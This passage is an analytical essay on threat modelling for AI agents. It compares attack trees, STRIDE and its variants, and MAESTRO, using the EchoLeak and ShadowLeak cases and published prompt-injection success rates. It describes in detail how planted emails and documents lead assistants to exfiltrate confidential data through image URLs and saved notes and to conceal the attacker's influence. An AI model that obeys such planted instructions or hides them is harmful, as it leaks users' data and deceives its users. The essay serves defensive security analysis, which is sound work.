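The analyst gives each of the lowest nodes, called leaves, a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. In one version of Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack is to bribe an employee for $20,000. If the company pays the employee better and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threatening the employee is now the cheapest attack.

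The values can also be probabilities. Every number in the tree below is invented. The indented lines under a node are its children.

```
GOAL: the rival receives a contract (Zone 3)                 0.081
AND
|-- Planted text changes a later session (Zones 1 to 4)      0.09
|   AND
|   |-- The document is in the store (Zone 1)                1
|   |   OR
|   |   |-- An employee imports an outside file (Zone 1)
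|   |   |-- Someone alters a trusted file (Zone 1)
|   |-- A search returns the passage (Zone 3 to 1)           0.5
|   |-- The planner obeys and saves a note (Zone 2 to 4)     0.3
|   |-- A later session obeys the note (Zone 4 to 2)         0.6
|
|-- The mail tool can reach the rival (Zone 3)               0.9
    OR
    |-- The tool accepts any address (Zone 3)
    |-- The rival's address is permitted (Zone 3)
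```

The document has a value of 1 because the calculation starts after the rival has planted it. Each later figure in that branch is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the analyst can multiply them to get 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.09, the chance that the assistant retrieves and obeys a planted document, including through the note. Multiplying by 0.9 for an open egress route gives 0.081.

That last multiplication is valid only if the two branches are independent. They may not be, since a company that lets its assistant write to any address may also be careless about the files it imports.

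The tree also leaves out the order of the steps. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) defines an attack on a static attack tree as a set of basic steps, and a set has no order. The analyst therefore has to keep the written scenario to show that a week passes between saving the note and sending the mail.

A misplaced AND is a more serious problem. Schneider's tree for stolen developer credentials requires the malicious MCP server to reach the credentials directly. If a team isolates the server, that node becomes zero and so does the whole path. But an isolated server can still receive the credentials from the planner, so the tree needs an OR there.

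No calculation would reveal that mistake. Schneier suggests giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary. He accepts that the analyst may still forget an attack.

### One attempt and fifty attempts

Suppose the team can add only one new control. It could install a filter that looks for hidden instructions in retrieved passages. In his talk, Schneider says such a filter blocks about 85% of injections, but he gives no source. At that rate, the chance that the assistant retrieves and obeys a planted document falls from 0.09 to 0.0135, and the chance of the whole attack falls to 0.012.

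The team could instead add an egress allow-list, a list of addresses that the mail tool may write to. If this cuts the chance of an open route from 0.9 to 0.1, the attack's chance of success is 0.009. After one attempt, the two controls look almost equally good.

The rival can plant more than one document, though. Let p be the chance that the assistant retrieves and obeys any one of them, r the chance that the egress route is open, and n the number of documents. If the documents succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one contract gets out is:

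P(n) = r × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

| Control | 1 document | 5 documents | 50 documents | 200 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.081 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Filter | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Allow-list | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

After 50 documents, the filter has only halved the risk, while the allow-list still cuts it by a factor of nine. Each new document is another chance for the filter to fail. The allow-list either blocks the rival's address for all 50 documents or for none of them, so more documents don't give the attacker more chances to get past it.

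As the number of documents grows, the result approaches r. In this model, a filter means the attacker needs more documents but does not change the eventual risk, while the allow-list lowers it.

The two probabilities also mean different things. The 85% is how often the filter works, while the 0.1 reflects the team's uncertainty about whether its own list contains an address that the rival can use.

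An analyst who overlooks this difference will underrate the allow-list. Repeating the one-document figure of 0.009 fifty times gives 1 − 0.991⁵⁰, or about 0.36, instead of 0.10. This calculation treats the mail route as if it were reset at random for each document. The correct tree has 50 document branches that share one mail route. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* stresses that the right calculation depends on whether branches share nodes. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) warns that passing probabilities up a tree requires extra assumptions, such as independence between all the leaves.

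### Are repeated attempts independent?

The figure of 0.44 for the filter assumes that each document has an independent chance of passing. If the rival plants 50 identical copies and the filter always gives the same result for the same text, either all of them pass or none do. The chance of a leak after 50 documents is then about 0.13, not much worse than with the allow-list. The rival can reword each copy to make the results more independent, but the versions may still be similar enough for the filter to catch them all.

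Tests with repeated attempts give some idea of how much this matters. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for up to 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives results for up to 200 attempts on a later model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) has more recent figures. The last column below shows what the one-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent.

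| Model and source | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (NIST) | 57% | 25 | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier on Security) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
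| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the attacker's success in every row, probably because each one-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard cases. If an attack always worked on 5% of targets and never on the rest, its success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a hundred. Real tests fall between this extreme and full independence.

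Repetition still helps the attacker a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose more than sixfold over 15 attempts. By the 200th attempt, attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 57.1% of cases with safeguards and 78.6% without them. In the worked example, too, a filter loses much of its value against a persistent attacker.

An attacker who learns between attempts may succeed more often than we would predict by assuming that attempts are independent. When NIST's researchers worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.4's failure rate rose about ninefold, to nearly 25%, when attackers could adapt over several turns. But all three of Amazon's Nova models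 did better in the longer conversations, and Cisco has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells security products.

The rival firm can't talk to the company's assistant. It plants a document and sees no result unless a contract arrives. But it could first test documents on an assistant of its own. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition in which attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. A rival that plants only documents it has already tested could have a much better chance of succeeding with its first one than the average attacker has.

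The number of attempts also depends on the company, because staff would have to import 50 suspicious brochures without anyone noticing. If someone became suspicious after five, the risk would be about 0.06 with the filter, compared with 0.04 with the allow-list. Controls on imports can therefore make a filter much more useful, even if they don't stop every planted document.

### Where the probabilities come from

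Schneier expected analysts to research the value of every node and update it as attacks became easier. This is difficult for an agent because small changes in the task can greatly change the result. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but the same kind of attack often worked through a graphical interface. An architect who used the coding result for a mail assistant would set the leaf to zero and remove the path from the tree.

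The malicious task matters too. NIST's 57% is an average over five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The theft rarely succeeded, but it would do far more damage than the email. NIST therefore recommends examining each task separately.

The chance also depends on when the agent reads the instruction. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, by placing the same hidden instruction in the results of different tool calls. The instruction worked in 12 of 20 trials at the first call, 4 of 20 at the second and 2 of 20 at the third. With so few trials, the true rate at the first call could be from about 39% to 78%. Even so, an analyst probably shouldn't use the same figure for a passage from the first search and one the planner reads near the end of a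 long task.

Filters vary just as much. Anthropic tested its Claude models in a web browser against an adaptive attacker program. Its improved safeguards cut the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 2.0%, a reduction of about 85%, which happens to match Schneider's figure. Its older safeguards had cut the rate only to 10.7%. On Claude Opus 4.5, the older safeguards lowered it only from 8.0% to 7.6%. A claim that a filter stops 85% of attacks is therefore meaningful only for a particular filter, model and set of attacks. Zorz describes test sets that mostly repeat one attack, and a filter that recognises that attack will appear to stop nearly everything in such a set.

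A perfect test score doesn't justify assuming that the attack success rate is zero either. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario were one independent trial, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about 2.3%. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would give an attacker about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

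Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's 2026 top ten for language model applications on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because companies already work hard to stop it, so few clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but it means nobody can estimate the chance of an attack from those databases.

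Some analysts use ratings instead of probabilities. Nagaraja and Bahsi built attack trees from the STRIDE findings for their healthcare assistant and rated each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. Likelihood depended on how much medical knowledge and technical skill an attacker would need. Misdiagnosis of a serious illness scored 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which gives a risk of 20. Mixing up two patients' information scored 3 for both likelihood and impact, which gives 9.

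These ratings are easier to defend than invented decimals, but they are the researchers' own judgements, and outside experts have not yet reviewed them. Nagaraja and Bahsi also rate each risk only by its most likely path, so the score does not change when a control is added to another path or when there are many attempts. Their method could not show why the filter and the allow-list differ after 50 documents.

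The company can avoid part of the problem by not estimating how the model or the filter will behave. OWASP advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model's output can reach. In the tree, this means setting the chance that the assistant obeys a planted document to 1. The risk is then 0.9 without the allow-list and 0.1 with it, almost the same as after 50 documents.

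The company still needs a figure for the mail route, but an administrator can investigate that directly by checking whether the mail tool accepts any address and who controls each address on the approved list. If the list is sound, 0.1 may be too high. But if the attacker is a supplier whose address the company has approved, the list doesn't stop him, and r is 1.

Data can also leave through the ticket tool, not just by mail. Schneider suggests in his talk that one network allow-list could cover data theft in several of his scenarios, but the list would let through stolen data encoded in a web address on a permitted site, which his own tree for the MCP attack includes. Before comparing percentages, the team should add every egress route to the tree and check which ones each control closes.

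## Does STRIDE miss these attacks? The argument and the replies

In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, data escaped by a route that an architect could easily omit from the tree. Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail and their company's files. It could not send email on its own, but researchers at Aim Security showed that a stranger could steal confidential data through it by sending a single message. Schneider opens his talk with this case, his main example of how every part of a vulnerable system can pass a STRIDE review.

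### What happened in EchoLeak

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public accounts:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot's search fetches the email along with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions. It adds an image to its answer and puts confidential details into the image's web address.
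4. The chat window loads the image automatically. The request goes through a Microsoft Teams service to the attacker's server, with the details in the address.

The employee doesn't click on anything and sees at most a broken image. The email also instructs Copilot not to mention it, so nothing in the answer suggests an outsider was involved.

Each part of the system was doing a job that Microsoft permitted:

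| Part | Permitted job | Role in the attack | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail intake | Accept mail from outside | Let the instructions in | A classifier that looks for injected prompts |
| Search | Fetch any mail or file that the employee can open | Put the stranger's email beside internal data | None that kept outside mail apart |
| Model | Answer from the fetched text | Wrote confidential details into an address | A filter that removes outside links from answers |
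| Chat window | Show the answer and load its images | Sent the request | A list of permitted sites |
| Teams service | Fetch content from a given address | Passed the request to the attacker | None; the service was on the permitted list |

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, with no action needed from customers, and disclosed it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip certain links and images from external email, and a reported option to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. They did not reproduce the attack, and Microsoft's filters are proprietary, so parts of their explanation are inference.

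Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

### The argument against STRIDE

Schneider imagines an analyst who reviews an assistant of this kind one component at a time. Mailbox access requires a login and is limited in scope. The search filters what it fetches. Only authorised users can reach the model, and the tools have permission checks and an allow-list. The analyst finds no fault in any of the four components and approves the system.

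The argument behind this example has three premises:

1. Analysts using STRIDE examine one element or interaction at a time.
2. Every step of an attack on an agent can be an operation that the system permits.
3. The harm comes from the order of the steps and from the meaning of the text that passes between them.

It follows that a review can pass every part of a system that is open to attack.

Schneider names three patterns that he thinks STRIDE handles badly, and they roughly match the premises. "Abuse of legitimate functionality" is the second premise. "Cross-zone causality" combines the first and third, because a fetched email changes a plan, the plan leads to an action, and the analyst assesses each separately. "Semantic state accumulation" belongs to the third premise. EchoLeak illustrates the first two patterns, but it is a weaker example of accumulation, since the email sat in the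 mailbox until a search found it. The supplier's false archive address, which the company assistant saved on Tuesday and used on Monday, fits that pattern better.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* reaches a similar view from experience developing TITO, a scanning tool that finds data flows in source code and sorts threats with a variant of STRIDE. Ordinary scanners correctly flag code that runs a system command. In an agent, though, a model may choose the command after reading untrusted text, and a warning about that one line of code doesn't show this. The article concludes that the attack surface is "the entire chain, not any single link".

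Schneider claims in his summary that methods like STRIDE "miss" multi-step attacks, but in a later heading he says only that STRIDE "can miss" them. The weaker claim is true of almost any method if the analyst is careless. To support the stronger one, he would have to show that a competent analyst using STRIDE properly would still approve the system. He reports that traditional threat modelling keeps producing incomplete results in his client work, but he gives no figures. The review with four passes is his own illustration of what an analyst "might conclude", so it can't show what competent analysts do.

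### Did every component pass?

The second premise fits EchoLeak less well than Schneider suggests. In his talk he says that the cause "wasn't a bug" and that there was "no injection vuln", but the public vulnerability record, assigned by Microsoft and reproduced by GCVE (2025), classes the flaw as injection. The record's title calls it "Information Disclosure", which is one of STRIDE's six categories. The attack therefore fits STRIDE's existing vocabulary, although a label chosen afterwards doesn't show that a STRIDE review would have found the flaw beforehand.

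Some components were also faulty in familiar ways. The link filter recognised one way of writing a link but missed another, so it was an incomplete list like those in the OpenClaw audit. Reddy and Gujral classify the weakness in the Teams service as server-side request forgery, a well-known web flaw in which an outsider gets a server to make requests for them. This makes the service another confused deputy. An analyst who checked it for elevation of privilege might well have asked who it was fetching pages for.

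Microsoft's three safeguards also suggest that its engineers had considered injected prompts and data theft through links. That makes EchoLeak a poor example of a threat that nobody modelled. It is a better example of how several imperfect controls can all fail in the same attack.

Schneider's imagined analyst also asks the wrong questions. For the model, the analyst checks who can log in to it, but it matters more whose text can influence it. For the search, the analyst records "no direct trust in retrieved content", yet the attack worked because the model acted on that content. The data left through the chat window, which isn't among the four components unless Schneider counts it as a tool connector. A stranger's text that makes the assistant use an employee's access is elevation of privilege, and a review that passes the planner without considering this is a poor STRIDE review.

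Schneider could reply that every agent that reads outside mail would fail such a review. Nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so the finding would stay open in every design and wouldn't help an architect choose between them. One assistant might be able to answer only the employee who asked, while another could also move money. Both would have the same elevation-of-privilege entry at the planner, even though they differ in what the planner can reach. I think this is the best argument for looking beyond single components, and it holds even if STRIDE does cover prompt injection.

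### STRIDE along a path

The first premise describes a common habit, and analysts can drop it. Schneider concedes that an EchoLeak-style attack stops looking compliant "if you STRIDE the attack path". Doing so for EchoLeak gives a finding at every step:

| Step | STRIDE finding |
|---|---|
| The stranger's email reaches the model | Elevation of privilege: the stranger gains the use of the employee's reading rights |
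| The model writes its answer | Tampering: the stranger changes an answer meant for the employee |
| The chat window loads the image | Information disclosure: the request carries confidential details |
| The Teams service forwards the request | Elevation of privilege: an outsider uses the service's place on the permitted list |
| The answer leaves out the email | Repudiation: the employee can't see who influenced the answer |

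The six categories are sufficient here, but the analyst has to find the attack path before filling in the table, and STRIDE has no step for that. Schneider's concession therefore does little to weaken his argument. STRIDE per interaction doesn't solve the problem either, because EchoLeak runs through several interactions. An analyst might rate "outside mail can distort an answer" as moderate and "the chat window loads outside images" as minor, and miss that together they let a stranger read the company's files.

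However, an analyst can stop an attack without describing it. If the minor finding about images had led to a rule that answers may not load external content, EchoLeak would have failed at the last step. Knowing the full attack path matters most when controls are unreliable or the budget covers only some of them, because the team then has to know which findings belong to the same attack.

Reddy and Gujral's comparison of defences illustrates this. They predict that strict limits on what the chat window may load would stop the theft and that labels on outside text would not. The comparison is theoretical. One sentence refers to "our tests", but the paper says elsewhere that they ran no experiments. Copilot already had a list of permitted sites, so the limits must also cover what each permitted site will fetch for others.

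### Tracing paths without zones

The third premise is sound, but security engineers knew it long before AI agents existed. Schneier published his attack trees in 1999. Microsoft's *Chapter 3*, from an older guide to threat modelling, tells analysts to identify threats while "keeping the goals of an attacker in mind". *Engineering Secure Software* (Meneely, 2012), from a university course, covers abuse and misuse cases before STRIDE. An abuse case describes how someone could use one of the system's intended functions to do harm, which is very close to Schneider's "abuse of legitimate functionality". Hernan and colleagues also followed their analysis of flows, stores and processes with a section on attack patterns.

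An analyst who combined these older techniques with STRIDE could have found the planted document's path through the company assistant. The six steps, the attack tree and the comparison of the filter with the allow-list in that worked example don't depend on the zone numbers. The gain over a component-by-component review may therefore come from tracing paths and owe little to the zones.

Zones could still make the search easier. The company assistant has eight components, so asking whether bad text in each one could cause harm at each of the others takes 56 questions. Grouping the components into four zones reduces this to 12, which a team could get through in one meeting. Working through the zones also leads the analyst to check places that are easy to forget, such as tool descriptions and saved notes.

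The 12 questions leave out anything that happens inside a zone and treat every source in Zone 1 alike. A short list of places to check, without any claim about trust, might work just as well. To find out, researchers would have to give one group the older path techniques and another group the same techniques plus zones. Comparing zones with STRIDE alone would not separate the effect of the zones from the effect of the path techniques.

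### Knowledge of language models

Analysts may also miss an attack because they don't know how language models behave, and neither paths nor zones solve that problem. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) accepts that STRIDE may not always cover threats specific to language models. He proposes a companion list of eight items: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphisation, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance on the model, missing security engineering, and biases. Analysts apply this list to the parts of a system that contain or call a language model, and still apply STRIDE to the whole system. He says ordinary data-flow diagrams need no new symbols for this.

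Shostack helped develop threat modelling at Microsoft, so his admission that STRIDE needs a companion carries some weight, though he also sells training in the subject. In *Why PHANTOM-B?* he says a team can apply the list in under an hour and that large cloud companies and banks helped validate it, but he gives no results.

Each item leads to questions about the system. One is whether the team controls the data that the model can access and where that data can be disclosed. Answering this honestly for Copilot would have meant discussing the employee's files and the chat window's images together. The list still focuses on one model at a time, so an analyst could apply it to both sessions in the contract example and miss the note that connects them.

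*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, argues instead that AI breaks the assumption that each part of a system has a fixed role. An agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and it may be a trusted insider for one process and a potentially hostile outsider for another.

Treating the agent as several types of element adds no new categories to STRIDE's table, because a process already gets all six, but it changes the questions within them. An analyst checking an ordinary process for spoofing asks whether someone could impersonate it. If the agent is treated as an actor, the analyst also asks whether it is really acting for the person named on the request. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations now begin by assuming that their own agents are insider threats.

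Bishop Fox also describes an agent for which STRIDE alone is enough. It takes an employee's request and looks up approved vendors and travel profiles in an internal database. It uses no outside services and makes no decisions of its own. Replacing it with an ordinary program would not materially change the threats. That is reasonable as long as only trusted staff can write to the database. If vendors can edit their own entries, untrusted text can reach the model.

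### New categories for STRIDE

Others have tried to repair STRIDE by changing its categories. They disagree about where prompt injection belongs:

| Source | Category for prompt injection |
|---|---|
| Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* | Spoofing and tampering |
| GenSecAI, in a framework for securing agents | Tampering |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI* | Elevation of privilege, renamed "alignment bypass" |
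| Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRIDE* | A new seventh category, "AI agent-specific attacks" |

The disagreement matters when analysts use the label to choose a control. Shostack avoids the problem by treating the items on his list as prompts for finding threats, so analysts don't have to classify the threats they find.

ASTRIDE's new category covers prompt injection, unsafe use of tools, and attacks on the agent's memory or reasoning. ASTRIDE is also an automated tool. Three models that can read images each examine a system diagram and list threats, and a fourth model merges the lists. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on part of a set of about 1,200 diagrams they had generated automatically.

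In one example, a model found only prompt injection before this training. Afterwards, it also found poisoned context in the reasoning component and unsafe tool calls in the execution component. These findings are sensible, but each is attached to a separate component, so an attack like EchoLeak could appear as three unconnected entries. The merging model might connect them, but its instructions don't call for an attack path, only for a category, an affected component, a description and a mitigation for each threat.

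Bandara and colleagues say ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy, but they report no accuracy figures. They show how the error fell during training, acknowledge signs of overfitting, and present sample outputs. They also don't compare the tool with an analyst using ordinary STRIDE, so the results can't show what the seventh category adds.

STRIDE-AI keeps STRIDE's six categories but redefines all of them. (Bandara and colleagues cite an earlier, separate method of the same name by Mauri and Damiani.) Spoofing becomes impersonating a model, tampering becomes poisoning data or models, and information disclosure becomes model inversion, in which an attacker recovers training data by querying the model. These are real threats, but the new definitions are narrower than the old ones. For example, EchoLeak stole mail and files that Copilot had just fetched, which did not have to be in the training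 data. An analyst who strictly followed the new definition of information disclosure would have no category for this theft.

"Alignment bypass" has a similar gap. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz define it as getting past a model's safety guardrails, for example to make it produce prohibited content. Forwarding a contract isn't prohibited, since the employee asks for it every week, and it becomes harmful only when a stranger gives the order. STRIDE's older term, elevation of privilege, describes that more accurately.

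Besides using threat categories, STRIDE-AI analysts map data flows across trust boundaries and build attack trees. These steps address the sequence of an attack, and an analyst could add them to ordinary STRIDE.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each. After they cleaned the retrieved text and put markers around it, the attacks' success rate fell from 80% to 15%. Some figures appear to be rounded, since 15% of 150 runs is 22.5. The test shows that the defences helped one small model, Llama-3-8b, against this set of attacks. It provides little evidence about the threat model, because an analyst using any method, or none, could have chosen the same defences.

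Novack (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, adds two categories to STRIDE and calls the result STRIDE+LM. "Lack of accountability" covers actions for which nobody is clearly responsible. "Misunderstanding" covers a model's bad judgements, whether caused by missing context or by an attacker. He finds that 7 of 25 threats on OWASP's lists can fall into the new categories, so by his count STRIDE's original six already cover most of the list, the other 18.

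The first addition overlaps with repudiation, although it also covers cases where a company never decided who is responsible for the agent. The second, "misunderstanding", usefully includes mistakes that involve no attacker, such as an agent booking the wrong flight. But the term describes almost everything that can go wrong inside a planner, so it gives an analyst little help in finding the cause. Novack works for Aiceberg, which sells explainability for AI, and he recommends explainable AI as one of the remedies.

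STRIDE+LM is easy to confuse with the older STRIDE-LM. A reply in the forum thread *What's STRIDE-LM?* traced the older name to Lockheed Martin, where LM stands for lateral movement, an attacker's progress from one part of a system to another. Lateral movement comes closer to addressing the problem of sequences than any of the newer categories. But checking an element for it shows only that an attacker could move on from there. The analyst still has to work out where the attacker would go and what he could do there.

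A new category gives the analyst one more question to ask about each element and flow. For the company assistant, asking it everywhere would raise the number of checks from nearly 70 to nearly 90, and each check would still cover only one element or flow. The extra question can help an analyst who would otherwise forget prompt injection. It can't correct the fault described in the first premise, if it is a fault, because the analyst still wouldn't have to connect the answers from separate checks.

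### What a zone walk can skip

Tracing attack paths has the opposite weakness. The analyst starts with content that an attacker controls and follows it until it does harm, so it's easy to miss problems that aren't on such a path, such as a missing log. The missing log doesn't help the rival firm get the contract, and tracing the planted document produced no entry for it. The STRIDE pass produced one because the analyst had to consider repudiation for both the user and the planner.

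ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, shows why the log matters. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes it, hidden instructions in an email led the agent to search the user's inbox and send what it found to the attacker's site. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers and browsers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, the provider fixed it in early August, and there was no evidence of a campaign against the public. An analyst checking the agent for repudiation should ask who holds the log of its web requests and whether the customer can read it.

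GenSecAI lists gaps in the approval trail as the agent version of repudiation. Suppose an employee approves an outgoing message and the planner then changes the recipient. Without a record of exactly what she approved, she can't prove that she never agreed to the new recipient.

Denial of service is just as easy to skip, partly because it may not need an attacker. GenSecAI's examples include endless loops of tool calls. The company assistant could start one if the ticket server kept returning an error and the planner kept retrying. No hostile text would cross between zones, but the company would pay for every call. Bishop Fox points out that an agent can also overload the database it reads, and that an agent with enough computing power for testing may become unusable when the whole staff starts using it.

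Schneider covers some of this in other parts of his method. He discusses the abuse of resources and cost as a gap in the AIUC-1 standard, and notes that the July 2026 version requires limits on tool use but still doesn't cover monitoring for abnormal spending. His final check on agents' identity includes the question of who acted. Both points come from the standards and checklists that he adds to the zones, so a team that stops after walking the paths won't reach them.

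The one-page checklist in Schneider's talk has no question about spending limits, and it mentions records only indirectly, by asking whether someone compares the agent's actions with the user's original intent. Schneider tells readers that they have a gap wherever they can't answer "yes", but "yes" is the dangerous answer to several questions, such as whether unchecked tool output can enter long-term memory.

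STRIDE's prompts don't guarantee that an analyst will find every threat either. In both experiments, repudiation was among the threats students identified least often. But an analyst who works through the categories has to write something down for each one, even if only that the threat doesn't apply, and a colleague can later challenge that entry.

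## How MAESTRO's layers and OWASP's threat lists differ from zones

Schneider supplements his zones with MAESTRO's layers and OWASP's lists. Other analysts start from the layers or the lists and use no zones.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. Ken Huang introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published in February 2025 on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), where he co-chairs the working groups on AI safety. He also runs a company that sells training and consulting on generative AI.

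Huang divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each, for a total of 50. The table gives one threat from each layer and shows which layer each part of the company assistant belongs to.

| Layer | What it covers | One of Huang's threats | In the company assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where agents meet users and other services | An attacker changes an agent's goal | The employees' use of the assistant; the ticket server |
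| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across all the other layers | An attacker poisons the data of an AI security tool | Login and permission checks |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Logs or dashboards expose private data | The log |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines and cloud services that run the agent | Malicious code in a container image, the package from which a server starts a program | The company's servers |
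| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits for building agents | Malicious code in a library | The harness |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, vector stores and RAG | Malicious data enters the RAG process | Mailbox, document index, notes |
| 1. Foundation models | The model itself | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave | The language model |

The planner doesn't fit in a single layer. Its model belongs in layer 1 and the loop around it in layer 3, while the text that misleads it comes from layer 2. This may be why prompt injection doesn't appear by name in any layer's list. Huang mentions it later, as the threat to a chatbot that accepts open-ended input. Memory poisoning is also missing from the lists, and the nearest entries are about poisoned data and compromised RAG.

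Layer 6 is supposed to cover security controls throughout the system, but every threat Huang lists there concerns AI agents that work as security tools. The company assistant doesn't use any, so the list wouldn't help its analyst check the login or the permissions.

### Huang's case against STRIDE

Schneider criticises STRIDE for hiding the order of an attack, while Huang criticises it for leaving out attacks on machine learning, the unpredictable behaviour of autonomous agents, and the effects of many agents interacting. Huang still considers STRIDE a good starting point, and he finds similar gaps in five other methods. One of these, PASTA, has a stage for modelling attacks, and Huang credits it with taking the attacker's point of view. He faults it mainly for being laborious and for lacking detailed guidance on AI.

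The complaint about machine learning is partly about vocabulary, because STRIDE's categories already cover attacks such as poisoning a model's training data (tampering) and copying a model by sending it many queries (information disclosure). Huang's lists also use STRIDE's terms, with denial of service in four of the layers and repudiation in layer 7. The lists are still useful, because an analyst who has never heard of these attacks will miss them, but they could be used alongside STRIDE's six categories.

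His point about interaction is stronger. In one of his examples, AI systems secretly coordinate to manipulate market prices. They may not need to impersonate anyone, alter data or exceed their permissions, so an analyst using STRIDE might find nothing to report.

### Threats that cross layers

Analysts using MAESTRO follow six steps. They divide the system among the seven layers, go through each layer's threat list, and look for threats that involve several layers. They then rate the threats by likelihood and impact, plan defences, and put these in place while monitoring for new threats.

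The search for cross-layer threats comes closest to a zone walk. Huang names five kinds:

| Cross-layer threat | How it works |
|---|---|
| Supply chain attack | A malicious library in layer 3 affects the agents in layer 7 |
| Lateral movement | An attacker gets into the servers in layer 4 and moves on to the data in layer 2 |
| Privilege escalation | An attacker gains rights in one layer and uses them in another |
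| Data leakage | Private data from one layer becomes visible through another |
| Goal misalignment cascade | Poisoned data in layer 2 changes one agent's goal, and that agent misleads others |

In Schneider's longest example, an attacker exploits a flaw in the container system (layer 4) to reach a running agent, then plants false data in the agent's data store (layer 2), and the model learns from that data at its next update (layer 1). This is an attack path, so analysts can trace attacks with layers as well. The path starts in the container system, which is outside his five zones because they cover only inputs, planning, tools, memory and messages between agents. He therefore has good reason to add the layers as a final check.

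The layers help less with the rival firm's planted brochure. Layer 2's list includes compromised RAG, and layer 7's includes goal manipulation and tool misuse, so the lists cover most parts of the attack. But Huang gives no method for putting those parts in order, and none of his steps would lead the analyst to ask what effect a saved note will have next week. Checking every layer against every other would take 42 questions, compared with 12 for the assistant's four zones.

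### Version 2.0

CSA released version 2.0 for open peer review on 22 June 2026. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) announces ten layers instead of seven, in three domains. The domains match those of a reference architecture that CSA published the same day, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026):

| Layers | Domain |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge |
| 4–7 | Agency, environment and execution |
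| 8–10 | Governance and accountability |

CSA wants designers to build security in from the start, mainly because a compromised agent resembles a malicious insider. It has legitimate credentials and can act on a company's live systems faster than a person could. Version 2.0 has layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management that cut across the others and enforce what CSA calls a "Trust Control Plane". In version 1, security and compliance was the only cross-cutting layer, and identity appeared mainly as a target in layer 7.

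The other reason is consistency. The reference architecture also relates its ten layers to the OWASP Top 10, CSA's own catalogue of AI controls and NIST's work on standards for agents, so a company could use the same layers for its design, threat model and controls.

The new numbering can cause confusion. Layer 5 covered testing and monitoring in version 1, but now belongs to the domain for agency and execution. Threat models that use MAESTRO's numbers need to state the version. Schneider's uses the old seven layers.

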